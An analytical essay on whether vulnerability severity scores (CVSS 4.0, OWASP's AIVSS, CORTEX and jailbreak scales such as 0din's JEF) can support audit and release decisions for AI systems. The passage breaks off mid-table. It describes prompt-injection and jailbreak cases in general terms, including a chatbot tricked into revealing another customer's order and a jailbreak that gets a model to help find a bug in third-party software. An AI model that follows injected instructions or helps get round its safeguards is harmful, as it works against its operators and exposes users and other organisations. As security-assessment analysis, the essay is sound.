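# Whether vulnerability severity scores support assurance and release decisions for AI systems

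## What a severity score is and which decisions it is asked to support

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets an attacker do something the system's owner did not intend. A severity score is a number, or a named band such as High or Critical, that rates how bad it would be if someone exploited a particular flaw. Security teams have scored ordinary software this way for about two decades, mainly to decide what to repair first. People now also use these scores for AI systems (chatbots, agents that act on a user's behalf, and the models underneath both), and for more than prioritizing repairs. An auditor may treat a score as grounds for passing or failing a system, and a developer may treat one as grounds for releasing or withdrawing a model.

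Whether a score can support these decisions depends on how it is produced. The standard scheme is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It is owned and maintained by FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. The current major version, 4.0, dates from November 2023.

### From a flaw to a number

Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst describes a flaw by choosing values for eleven base metrics. Five of them concern exploitability, or how hard the attack is:

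- Attack Vector is where the attacker has to be: anywhere on the network, on an adjacent network, logged in locally, or physically at the machine.
- Attack Complexity is High if the attacker must get around a built-in defence, and Low otherwise.
- Attack Requirements covers conditions that nobody put there as a defence but that still have to hold, such as winning a race between two processes.
- Privileges Required is the access the attacker must already have.
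- User Interaction is whether some other person has to take part, for instance by opening a file.

The other six metrics concern impact. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (someone changes what they should not) and availability (the service slows or stops) as None, Low or High, once for the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, and again for any subsequent system harmed as a result. If a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker delete files on the host computer, the virtual machine is the vulnerable system and the host is a subsequent one. FIRST draws the boundary between systems by function, so a database that serves only a smart speaker counts as part of the speaker.

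The choices are written in shorthand as a vector, in which AV:N stands for "Attack Vector: Network". FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains how a vector becomes a score. With the optional metrics included, there are about 15 million possible vectors and only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1. FIRST's working group sorted the vectors into 270 sets of roughly comparable severity and had experts compare the sets with one another. It then ranked the sets with Elo, the method that ranks chess players from their match results. Five of the working group's more than thirty members marked where they thought each severity band should begin, and the group averaged their answers. Finally, it compressed the ranking into the available scores and added small adjustments for differences within a set.

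A CVSS score ranks a vulnerability by expert opinion of its severity, not by measured damage, and the method does not imply that an 8.0 is twice as bad as a 4.0. The bands are None (0.0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

### Who assigns the scores

Most published scores belong to a CVE, a public identifier for one known software vulnerability. FIRST expects the organisation that maintains the product, or someone acting for it, to supply the base metrics, on the grounds that it knows the flaw best. For years, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, also aimed to analyse every CVE and add its own base score. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page, in a version last updated in June 2024, still promises this for all published records.

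That promise has been out of date since April 2026, when NIST announced a new model for the database, citing the growth in CVEs. The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST processed almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but that submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Under the new model, as SiliconANGLE (2026) described it, NIST no longer routinely issues its own score when the body that registered the CVE has provided one. CVEs outside NIST's priority categories are marked "Not Scheduled" and get no NIST score unless someone requests it or resources allow. Many flaws therefore now have only the score from whoever registered the CVE, often the maker of the flawed product, and some may have no score at all.

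When a vendor discloses a flaw but withholds the details, NVD staff assume the worst, and if they have no details at all, they assign a score of 10.0. A 10.0 in the database can therefore reflect either a catastrophic flaw or a lack of information from the vendor.

### Severity against risk

In its User Guide, FIRST warns against using the base score alone to assess risk, under the heading "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". NVD gives the same warning in its opening lines. Severity is how bad exploitation would be. Risk also depends on how likely exploitation is and on the circumstances of the affected system. A severe flaw may carry almost no risk if nobody can reach the machine it is in.

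CVSS lets the consumer, meaning the organisation that runs the software, adjust a severity score with two further groups of metrics. Threat metrics record whether attackers have working exploit code, and Environmental metrics record how the organisation has deployed the product and how much it depends on it. If the consumer doesn't fill these in, the calculation assumes the worst, including that attackers already have a working exploit. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, only three to five percent of CVEs have known exploits, so that assumption raises the score for the great majority.

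The guide gives an example of how much context can change a score. A flaw that gives a remote attacker full control of a network device has a base score of 9.3. The score drops to 8.7 behind a firewall, and to 7.7 with an intrusion prevention system that recognises the attack. FIRST considers a score with both kinds of metric filled in "much closer" to risk. The specification still excludes factors such as the number of customers a flaw affects, regulatory requirements, financial loss and harm to reputation, which an organisation has to weigh separately.

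### Three decisions that lean on the same number

Patch prioritisation is the job CVSS fits most naturally. A team has a list of known flaws and not enough hours, and it needs an order to work in. FIRST describes its scores as indicating the severity of a vulnerability relative to others, which is roughly what such a team wants. The cost of a mediocre ordering is real but bounded, since some flaws wait longer than they should and the team can reorder the list tomorrow. (Whether CVSS produces even a mediocre ordering is a matter of dispute.)

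In compliance sign-off, an auditor checks a system against a written rule, for example that no Critical flaw remains open. The readers FIRST names for its consumer guide include auditors who assess organisations against PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, or FedRAMP, the US government's authorisation programme for cloud services. When a rule sets a threshold, a rough ordering of flaws is not enough, because different scorers must place the same flaw on the same side of the threshold. The network device discussed earlier would fail the rule at 9.3 but pass at 8.7, behind the firewall. FIRST leaves it to the organisation, perhaps together with its auditor, to decide how much a given safeguard changes the metrics, and suggests documenting the choice and possibly having management sign it off. That is reasonable practice, but a pass can then depend on one judgement about one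 metric.

Deciding whether to release a system or keep it in service requires a claim about the whole system, including flaws that nobody has found yet. FIRST designed CVSS to rate individual vulnerabilities, and scoring even two known flaws in combination takes extra work. Suppose one flaw lets a remote attacker run code with little effect if a user clicks something, and another lets a local user take over the machine. Together they let a remote attacker take over the machine. The User Guide explains how to score such a chain by combining the easier way in with the worse outcome, but the analyst has to know both flaws and notice that they connect.

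No such procedure exists for undiscovered flaws. If a developer's testers find ten flaws, all Medium, the scores describe only those ten. Whether an eleventh would be Critical depends on how hard the testers looked and where, which no score records. A short list of mild findings could come from a secure system or from a brief search.

A release gate is a condition that a system must meet before its developer deploys or updates it. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a whole system meets a stated safety or security claim. "No open Critical flaws" works well as a release gate, but a system can meet it without providing much assurance.

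### Two example flaws

AI systems have kinds of flaws that CVSS's designers were not mainly thinking about. Prompt injection and jailbreaks are two of the most discussed.

A prompt injection is text placed in an AI system's input that makes the system follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and all other text in one stream, and cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. The text may come directly from the attacker or be in a web page or email that the system reads. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards against harmful use. The two can be worded similarly, but they differ mostly in who is harmed. A prompt injection typically makes an application act against the interests of its owner or its other users, while a jailbreak gets the model to help its own user with something the developer has forbidden.

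**Flaw A** is a prompt injection in a shop's customer-service chatbot. The chatbot can look up orders. An attacker with an ordinary customer account types a message that makes it fetch and display another customer's order. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, uses nearly the same case to argue that CVSS still suits many AI security findings. An analyst might score it like this:

| Metric | Value | Reason |
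|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network | The chatbot is on the shop's public website |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low | The shop has no filter that the attacker must defeat |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | None | The attack works under ordinary conditions |
| Privileges Required (PR) | Low | The attacker needs a customer account |
| User Interaction (UI) | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
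| Confidentiality, vulnerable system (VC) | Low | The attacker sees some restricted data, with limited harm |
| Integrity and availability, vulnerable system (VI, VA) | None | No data changes and the service keeps running |
| All impacts on subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | None | No other system suffers |

The vector is AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:N/VC:L/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N, which should score 5.3 (Medium). The Medium rating deserves more trust than the exact score, because the User Guide gives 5.1 for a database flaw that, under the specification's rules, belongs in the same group as flaw A and should have the same score.

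Those rules also make the score coarser than it looks. Flaw A is in the lowest impact level, and because there is no milder group to adjust towards, differences within that level don't change the score. A chatbot that leaked the order, altered it and slowed down the shop's website, each to a Low degree, would get the same score as Flaw A.

The value for Privileges Required is open to argument. FIRST says that accounts people can create for themselves generally do not count as a privilege requirement if attackers can grant themselves the privileges as part of the attack. If anyone can register with the shop in a minute, an analyst could choose None, which would raise the score. Such disagreements are ordinary in vulnerability scoring, and CVSS can still record the leaked order as a loss of confidentiality.

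**Flaw B** is a jailbreak in which a user bypasses a model's safeguards and has it find a previously unknown bug in another organisation's software. The attacker reads no private data on the model's own system, changes nothing there, and does not interrupt the service, so all the impacts on the vulnerable system are rated None.

FIRST's guidance weighs against recording the harm under subsequent systems, even though other people's software is now in danger. Analysts should limit impact to an outcome they are confident the attacker can achieve, and the User Guide applies this strictly. If a flaw discloses an administrator's password to a remote attacker, the analyst scores only the loss of confidentiality, because nobody knows whether the attacker can reach a login prompt. An attacker who merely knows about a bug is even further from doing damage than one who has the password. The procedure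 for chains does not help either, because it covers flaws that an attacker can exploit only once some other precondition holds, and anybody who learned of the bug by other means could exploit it without the jailbreak.

With no impact anywhere, flaw B gets 0.0. In practice it would probably not be scored at all. NVD staff do not assess vectors without impacts, because under the CVE Program's definition a flaw that does not harm confidentiality, integrity or availability should not have a CVE record. The bug that the model found may well receive a CVE and a high score, but both would attach to the other organisation's product, and the jailbreak that brought the bug to light would not be recorded.

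### What lies outside the range of CVSS

By their scores of 5.3 and 0.0, the leaked order is a worse problem than flaw B. Few people who run AI systems would agree, at least if the bug were in widely used software. Flaw B scores 0.0 because CVSS does not rate its kind of harm, not because it is harmless. CVSS rates what exploitation does to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of identifiable systems, so an AI flaw that works in that way, such as flaw A, can have a sensible score. A flaw whose harm lies in what the model tells its user or does for them scores 0.0.

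Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, describe a related gap. An attack on an AI system may degrade the quality of its decisions without directly affecting any of the three properties. They add that a model which keeps learning from new data can change after the analyst has scored it. They propose new metrics and regular rescoring but concede that the question remains open, as their worked example shows. They give 9.0 to an attack that infers whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and support that score with one sentence of explanation and no formula.

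The Safety metric in CVSS 4.0 does not close the gap, because it concerns physical injury. It applies where exploiting a vulnerability could predictably injure a person, and it can raise a score only if the injury is at least major. The vulnerability must also be technical and affect the system's integrity or availability. A prompt injection that made an AI-controlled infusion pump change a patient's dose would qualify. Even then, the base score would stay the same, because Safety enters the calculation only when the organisation running the pump sets it among the Environmental metrics. A vendor can also flag Safety, but only as a Supplemental metric, which never changes the score.

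A chatbot that produces hateful text on demand meets none of these conditions. Barlow uses that example and makes the same distinction between the Safety metric and "AI safety" in the sense of harmful or unacceptable model behaviour. She adds that the harm depends on the setting, and is quite different in marketing for a children's book than on an internal company page. She proposes a severity table that each customer helps to design around its own worst cases. Barlow writes for Intigriti, which sells this service, so her proposal deserves some caution, but her distinction between the two meanings of safety follows from FIRST's own definitions.

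People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do next. Some would keep CVSS and add AI factors to it, as the software-security foundation OWASP does in AIVSS, its scoring system for AI agents. Others start from cases like flaw B and would rate a jailbreak by capability gain, meaning what it lets an attacker do that other available tools don't. A third group would prioritize patches by exposure and exploitability, using SSVC, a decision tree that gives an action instead of a score, or EPSS, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Still others think a developer should release a system only on evidence about the whole system, presented, for example, in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

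## The case for adding AI-specific factors to CVSS

The same flaw can occur in a chatbot that only answers questions and in an agent that sends email, runs code and keeps information between sessions. An analyst who looks only at the flaw could give it the same CVSS score in both. OWASP's AIVSS project argues that the flaw in the agent deserves a higher score, because an attacker who takes control of the agent can do anything the agent can.

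AIVSS is still a draft. More than 100 experts worked on version 0.5, according to Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security*. In November 2025, *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 was due in 2026. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on March 19 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Version 1.0 does not seem to have appeared since, and VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* still cited version 0.8 in June. OWASP says version 0.8 incorporates more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5. OWASP published that version with a mapping to AIUC-1, a compliance standard for AI agents.

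### Why an agent could make a flaw worse

OWASP's main illustration is SQL injection, an old kind of flaw in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. A SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 is dangerous in a passive reporting tool. OWASP calls the same technical flaw catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. It calls what the agent adds a "force multiplier".

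The argument for that term rests on three claims. Agents can chain vulnerabilities on their own to reach a goal. They turn natural language into actions on other systems, so a flaw can spread from one system to another. They also behave probabilistically, so an attack may work on some attempts and fail on others.

The first two claims support a higher score, but it is less clear that the claim about probability does. In AIVSS, more variance can only raise the score. Variable behaviour does make an agent harder to test, since an attack that fails today may work tomorrow. But it also hinders the attacker, and an attack that works one time in twenty usually does less damage than a reliable one.

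CVSS 4.0 can also express part of the difference between the reporting tool and the agent through its metrics for harm to subsequent systems. OWASP tells analysts to score these metrics according to everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools, its delegated tasks and other agents. This raises the score for the agent's reach before AIVSS adds anything. The case for adding AI-specific factors is stronger for memory, missing logs and the ability to act without approval, because the CVSS base metrics do not cover them.

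AIVSS can also guide repairs. When the agent's characteristics add much more to the score than the flaw itself, OWASP advises constraining the agent (less autonomy, fewer tools, shorter memory, more human oversight) instead of concentrating on a patch. This is good advice for prompt injection, since nobody has a patch for its underlying cause, and a CVSS base score would not point to it.

### Ten factors and two formulas

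The analyst starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score. OWASP rules out version 3.1 because its metrics are not directly comparable. The analyst then rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxed or non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of a cloud account |
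| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and retrieval | Natural language directly drives actions |
| Context | Takes no account of its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same output | Some variance, within strict guardrails | High variance and weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
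| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, for example per tool | Takes on roles, or crosses customer boundaries, as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among many agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

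The sum of the ratings, from 0 to 10, goes into an intermediate value called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), which is the uplift that AIVSS adds to the CVSS score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The first term, 10 − CVSS, is the gap between the base score and the top of the scale. The agent's factor sum determines how much of that gap is added to the base score. OWASP's SQL injection example has a base score of 8.0 and becomes Critical once the factor sum reaches 5.0.

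The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. OWASP chose this default because an exploit for an agent is often plain language that needs no programming, and because attackers' own AI systems can quickly turn a description of a flaw into an attack. The multiplier makes the AIVSS score depend slightly on likelihood as well as severity, but it affects only the uplift.

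The mitigation factor is 1.00 by default and for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial safeguards and 0.67 for strong ones. The analyst rounds the result to one decimal place and assigns it a severity rating using the CVSS bands.

Flaw A, the shop chatbot that displays another customer's order, has a CVSS score of 5.3. Its ratings might be:

- 1 for language, since a typed message directly triggers the order lookup.
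- 1 for non-determinism, because the guardrails are weak.
- 0.5 each for autonomy, context, opacity and persistence.
- 0 for tools, which are read-only, and for identity, multi-agent and self-modification.

The sum is 4.0. With the default multiplier, the uplift is 4.7 × 0.4 × 0.97, or about 1.8. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.1, which moves Flaw A from Medium to High.

That rating is defensible for a leak of customer data, but one different judgment would have lowered it to Medium. If the analyst had considered the guardrails strict enough for 0.5 on non-determinism, the sum would have been 3.5 and the score 6.9.

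### What OWASP asks for before a release

Section 4.2 of the version 0.8 document explains how to use the scores in release decisions. OWASP asks organisations to define risk tiers and build gates into their development process. It says high-risk agents should go to a "lightweight" release committee or approval checkpoint before production, so that someone at the right level acknowledges, reviews and accepts the elevated risk.

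OWASP proposes two standing bodies, an AI Governance Board and an AI Risk Classification Committee. The board includes the head of information security, the general counsel, the privacy and compliance officers and other senior leaders, including one who can judge the effects on people and the organisation. It decides which classes of agent the organisation allows, where they may run and the minimum controls for each risk tier. The committee, drawn from security, privacy and engineering, uses AIVSS scores and "qualitative judgment" to rate each system as High, Moderate or Low risk before deployment and again when the system changes substantially.

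The committee's rating determines how much review and testing a system needs before release. It also determines whether the system needs extra controls, such as more red-teaming (testing by people acting as attackers) or human approval steps, and whether the decision must go to the board or the release committee. Lower-risk systems can go through a shorter process.

Section 4.2 sets no numerical cut-off, and OWASP does not say that a Critical finding blocks a release or that a Low one permits it. It also gives no rule for turning a list of scored findings into one system rating, and the three system ratings do not correspond to the four severity bands. The committee has to use its judgement to rate the system and decide on release.

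Section 4.1 adds that organisations should repeat the assessment when the architecture changes materially, when new attack patterns or regulatory guidance appear, and at scheduled risk reviews. They should also consider how agents, tools and workflows interact, because a combination may create a risk that no component poses alone. OWASP's disclaimer describes the scores as one input among many and says using the framework does not guarantee or certify a system's security.

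OWASP therefore uses the score mainly to decide how thoroughly to review a system before release. This is a more modest use than letting the score decide whether to release, and it is easier to defend. An organisation that automatically blocks a release over a High finding is applying its own rule, and it needs to know how the formula scores findings near the High threshold.

### What the formula does to OWASP's own examples

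OWASP works through one scenario for each of its ten risk categories, using the default threat multiplier and no mitigation. The last column below shows the same results with the factor for strong mitigation applied.

| OWASP's scenario | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS | With strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 Critical | 9.0 | 9.9 Critical | 6.6 |
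| An agent keeps and uses old administrator credentials | 8.7 High | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical | 6.5 |
| A crafted message causes errors in other agents | 7.1 High | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical | 6.3 |
| An attacker compromises the agent that directs the others | 9.4 Critical | 9.5 | 10.0 Critical | 6.7 |
| A deepfake is used to extort a chief executive | 7.4 High | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical | 6.2 |
| An insider poisons a PR agent's document store | 5.8 Medium | 7.5 | 8.9 High | 5.9 |
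| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 Medium | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical | 6.1 |
| A tampered software library takes over the host | 9.3 Critical | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical | 6.5 |
| Missing logs make an incident untraceable | 5.3 Medium | 6.5 | 8.3 High | 5.5 |
| Gradual prompting shifts an assistant's goal | 2.1 Low | 6.5 | 7.1 High | 4.7 |

CVSS rates three of the ten Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. The gap between the lowest and highest scores shrinks from 7.3 points under CVSS to 2.9 under AIVSS.

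Some of these score changes are improvements. AIVSS raises the case of an agent that can cut off a city's water from Medium to Critical, and few people would call that a Medium problem. But OWASP's base vector for the case rates every impact on subsequent systems as None, although the pumps are arguably a separate system from the agent. A fuller CVSS assessment would have raised the score before AIVSS applied any uplift.

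With a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multiplier, the AIVSS score before mitigation is about 7.3 plus 0.27 times the CVSS score. Every flaw with that factor sum therefore rates at least High, whatever the flaw does, and each extra CVSS point adds only about a quarter of a point. OWASP's reporting format accepts a CVSS score of 0.0. With that CVSS score, Flaw B, the jailbreak that helps a user find a bug in someone else's software, would score 7.3 in such an agent because of the agent's characteristics, regardless of what the attacker learned.

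(Art Manion, then a technical manager at CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related complaint about CVSS itself. In TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, he objected to any implication that the average vulnerability is High or even Medium. OWASP chose its ten scenarios to illustrate serious risks, so they are no random sample, but all ten end up High or above.)

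It is also unclear what the ten factors describe. The rubric defines them as properties of the agent, such as whether natural language drives its actions, but in the examples OWASP often rates the attack instead. It gives the tampered library 0 for language because that attack does not involve natural language, regardless of how the agent uses it otherwise. In the deepfake example, several ratings describe the attacker's own agent. Analysts could get different sums depending on whether they follow the rubric or the examples.

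Several ratings also count something the base score already includes. In the missing-logs example, the CVSS vector records the incomplete logs as a Low loss of integrity, and OWASP then gives opacity a full point because the agent's actions can't be observed. Opacity is 1 in all ten examples, and autonomy is 1 in nine. Because these two factors hardly vary, they raise every score but do little to separate one finding from another.

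The AIVSS formula adds the ten factors with equal weight, even though they are described as multipliers. If capabilities multiplied one another, full autonomy would matter much more in an agent with powerful tools than in one with no tools. In AIVSS, full autonomy adds one point to the factor sum in both cases. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each risk category to guide the analyst, but the list is not part of the calculation.

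OWASP cites a December 2025 survey of its contributors as an "external validation signal". The contributors ranked access-control violations as the most severe of the ten categories, followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. Untraceability and cascading failures came lower. In the worked examples, however, goal manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score and cascading failures come fifth. This mismatch proves little, because each example is one scenario and the contributors ranked whole categories, but the survey hardly validates the scores. It is also not external, because the respondents helped to write the framework, and OWASP doesn't say how many there were.

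The average ratings of the ten categories differed by at most 31% of the available range, which OWASP interprets as support for treating agent risks as tightly connected. But averages can also be close when respondents disagree, and the two explanations can't be distinguished without the individual answers.

### How much one rating can change

The goal-manipulation example has the largest uplift, from 2.1 to 7.1, and OWASP uses it to show that the agent can be the main source of risk. Its severity rating is also the easiest to change. Lowering any one non-zero factor by half a step reduces the score to 6.7, which moves the rating from High to Medium.

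One of those factors, self-modification, is open to that challenge. OWASP gives the assistant 1 on the grounds that the attacker's prompting causes it to update its own goal. Under OWASP's rubric, an agent gets 1 if it can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code, and 0.5 if it can change only its own prompts or settings. The assistant in the example uses no external tools, and a second analyst could reasonably give it 0.5 or even 0.

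The poisoned document store scores 8.9, near the top of the High range. Raising one of its factors by half a step takes it to 9.1, which is Critical.

A half-step matters most when the CVSS score is low, because the score has more room to rise. It changes the score by almost 0.4 points in the goal-manipulation example, but by only 0.03 for the agent that infects internal systems. The least precise part of the method therefore has the most influence on flaws with low CVSS scores. AIVSS can also add the most for these flaws, since a flaw scored at 9.4 would get attention anyway.

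### Mitigation and the 6.7 ceiling

Scores are capped at 10 before mitigation, and strong mitigation multiplies them by 0.67, so a strongly mitigated finding can score at most 6.7, below the 7.0 threshold for High. With strong mitigation, all ten of OWASP's examples become Medium, including the agent that infects internal systems. A release gate that allowed no High or Critical findings would therefore never block a release over a finding that an analyst had rated as strongly mitigated.

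Partial mitigation has a factor of 0.83, which limits every score to 8.3 and so rules out a Critical rating. OWASP's definition of partial mitigation includes safeguards that nobody has validated against realistic attacks. But in the same section, OWASP tells analysts to keep the factor at 1.00 unless they can demonstrate effective, validated mitigations. An untested input filter therefore gets 0.83 under the definition and 1.00 under the instruction, which could decide whether a severe finding is rated Critical.

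OWASP chose 0.67 as the lowest factor because it thinks no safeguard can fully remove the risk that agents add through unpredictable behaviour. That is a reason to limit how far safeguards reduce the uplift, but the factor multiplies the whole score, including the CVSS part, which OWASP calls a "baseline risk floor". The first example has a CVSS score of 9.4 and ends at 6.6, well below that floor. If the factor applied only to the uplift, the same finding would score 9.8. However, even an excellent safeguard would then hardly change the score of a severe flaw.

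The formula can also count the same safeguard twice. A human approval step lowers the autonomy rating, tight limits on tools lower the tools rating, and strict guardrails lower the non-determinism rating. These safeguards are also mitigations, and OWASP gives no rule for excluding them from the mitigation factor.

Take the water-treatment agent, which scores 9.2, and suppose the operator adds a well-tested rule that a human must approve every command:

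| Where the analyst records the approval rule | AIVSS score |
|---|---|
| In autonomy only (from 1 to 0) | 8.9 High |
| In the mitigation factor only (0.67) | 6.1 Medium |
| In both | 5.9 Medium |

The choice between the first two rows changes the score by 2.8 points and one severity band, while counting the rule twice lowers it by only another 0.2 points. So two careful analysts could agree on every fact about the agent and still disagree about whether it passes a gate set at High.

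### Doing arithmetic on ratings

The ratings None, Partial and Full are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no defined distances between them. Nothing shows, for example, that Partial lies exactly halfway between None and Full. Adding or multiplying the numbers assigned to these ratings therefore gives results that depend partly on the choice of numbers.

This can happen in AIVSS. If Partial counted as 0.25 instead of 0.5, the levels would stay in the same order, but the deepfake example would score 9.2 and the cascading failure 9.1, reversing their order under OWASP's own numbers. The water-treatment agent would also drop from Critical to High, and the assistant with the shifted goal from High to Medium, without any new information about either system.

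CVSS has faced this objection for years, most prominently from CERT/CC. The core criticism is that a formula needs a justification for the numbers it gives to ratings and for the way it combines them, and that CVSS had not supplied one. CERT/CC researchers set out the case in a 2018 white paper, *Towards Improving CVSS*. The security researcher Dave Aitel recommended that paper in a January 2019 mailing-list post, *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, and compared CVSS to a buggy compression algorithm that puts complex qualitative data on a number line. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021) argued for reform in *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

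They were criticising version 3, which gave each of the analyst's choices a fixed weight and put the weights into an equation. FIRST built version 4.0 from expert comparisons of whole groups of vectors, so the objection now has less force against CVSS. AIVSS brings the arithmetic back by subtracting the CVSS score, which is a position in an expert ranking, from 10. It treats the difference, 4.7 for flaw A, as a quantity of harm, although the difference has no unit. The formula then multiplies it by a sum of ten more ordinal ratings.

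The odd construction of such a formula would matter less if its results matched what experts independently judged or what incidents later showed. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) set out to measure the CVSS base score equation in a NIST study with co-authors from companies such as Cisco, Dell and Microsoft. OWASP reports no comparable study of AIVSS.

OWASP concedes much of this. In a section on the scores' statistical limits, it says that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 does not represent the same difference in impact as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It advises analysts never to average scores across findings, and to read the band rather than the decimal. Under this rule, 9.4 and 9.7 count as equally urgent, while the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 still matters because it crosses a boundary. OWASP calls 0.67 a provisional value that its designers set by consensus, and plans to calibrate it once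 organisations report how well their mitigations work. Its team is also drafting a version of the SSVC decision tree for use alongside the scores.

The advice against averaging is right. Reading only the bands avoids false precision within a band, but it makes the result depend more on where the boundaries fall, and the half-step and the recoded Partial both moved findings across a boundary. It also makes prioritisation harder, because seven of the ten examples become equally urgent and a team that follows the advice has two levels to work with instead of the four CVSS gave it.

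It is also fair to call 0.67 provisional, but small adjustments won't help. The factor for strong mitigation would have to rise to about 0.70 for even the worst possible finding to remain High, and to about 0.90 for it to remain Critical. At 0.90, a strong safeguard would lower the score by only a tenth, which may be too little.

The ten AIVSS factors can give people something specific to disagree about, which is a better defence of them than the formula. Manion, a critic of scoring, allowed in the TechTarget interview that CVSS metrics can make an argument more concrete, as when a vendor claims that a flaw is unreachable from the network and an analyst thinks otherwise. For agents, a security team and a developer can settle questions such as "Can it act without approval?" and "Does it remember things between sessions?" by looking at the system, and the answers point to particular repairs.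 OWASP makes the single score the main output and the factor ratings optional supporting evidence, but for most purposes the ratings look more useful than their sum.

### CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) goes further than AIVSS by scoring likelihood, regulation and context along with severity. It sorts more than 1,200 incidents from a public database into 29 groups of AI vulnerability and rates each group's likelihood by how often it appears in the database. It then multiplies likelihood by an impact rating and passes the product through a curve that flattens towards 1. The result makes up 35% of the final score, which runs from 0 to 1. The other 65% comes from five modifiers for the setting, the level of regulation, technical exposure, public reach and the risk left after safeguards. For a general-purpose public chatbot, the modifiers contribute about 0.44 whatever the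 vulnerability is, and the rest of the score can add at most 0.35. Scores therefore run from 0.438, which two groups receive despite a likelihood of zero, to 0.770, and no group can reach the Critical tier, which starts at 0.85. The scores barely move in simulations that vary the inputs, but the simulations cover only the small variations that the researchers assumed. CORTEX also scores types of flaw, whereas CVSS and AIVSS score individual flaws. Flaw A scores 0.756, which counts as High, whether an analyst files it under prompt injection or leakage of personal data, and a prompt injection that did no harm would get the same score.

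## The case for rating a jailbreak by what it gives an attacker

Neither CVSS nor AIVSS measures what an attacker learns from Flaw B, the jailbreak that helps a user find a bug in someone else's software. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, propose a separate scale for jailbreaks. It starts from capability gain, which is what the jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has.

Developers want such a scale partly because they don't expect jailbreaks to go away. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), probably no AI model can be made fully resistant to them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof by the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can hold against every adversarial prompt. If every model has jailbreaks, people can't judge how worried to be just from the discovery of one more. Anthropic made its proposal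 as it restored access to Claude Fable 5, which it had withdrawn in June 2026 when the US government responded to a reported jailbreak with export controls. It complained that there was no agreed standard for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first or for governments to decide when to act.

A jailbreak can also defeat a safeguard but give the attacker almost nothing. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the "safety margin". A minor jailbreak only gets the model to do routine, harmless work that falls within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Simply counting bypasses would give all three the same weight.

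### Scoring how widely a jailbreak works

An older scheme comes from 0din, which pays researchers who report jailbreaks to it. In 0din's *Quantifying the Unruly*, the argument for a score is that CVSS gave security researchers a common language for setting priorities and that jailbreaks need one too. 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives the formula, which produces a score from 0 to 10:

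JEF = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × retargetability + 0.3 × fidelity)

Each term is a fraction from 0 to 1. The first two are the shares of tested AI companies and tested models on which the jailbreak works. Retargetability is the share of tested subjects, such as illegal drugs or copyrighted text, to which an attacker can redirect it. Fidelity is the average quality of the output. 0din works through this example:

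| Term | Test result | Fraction | Weight | Contribution |
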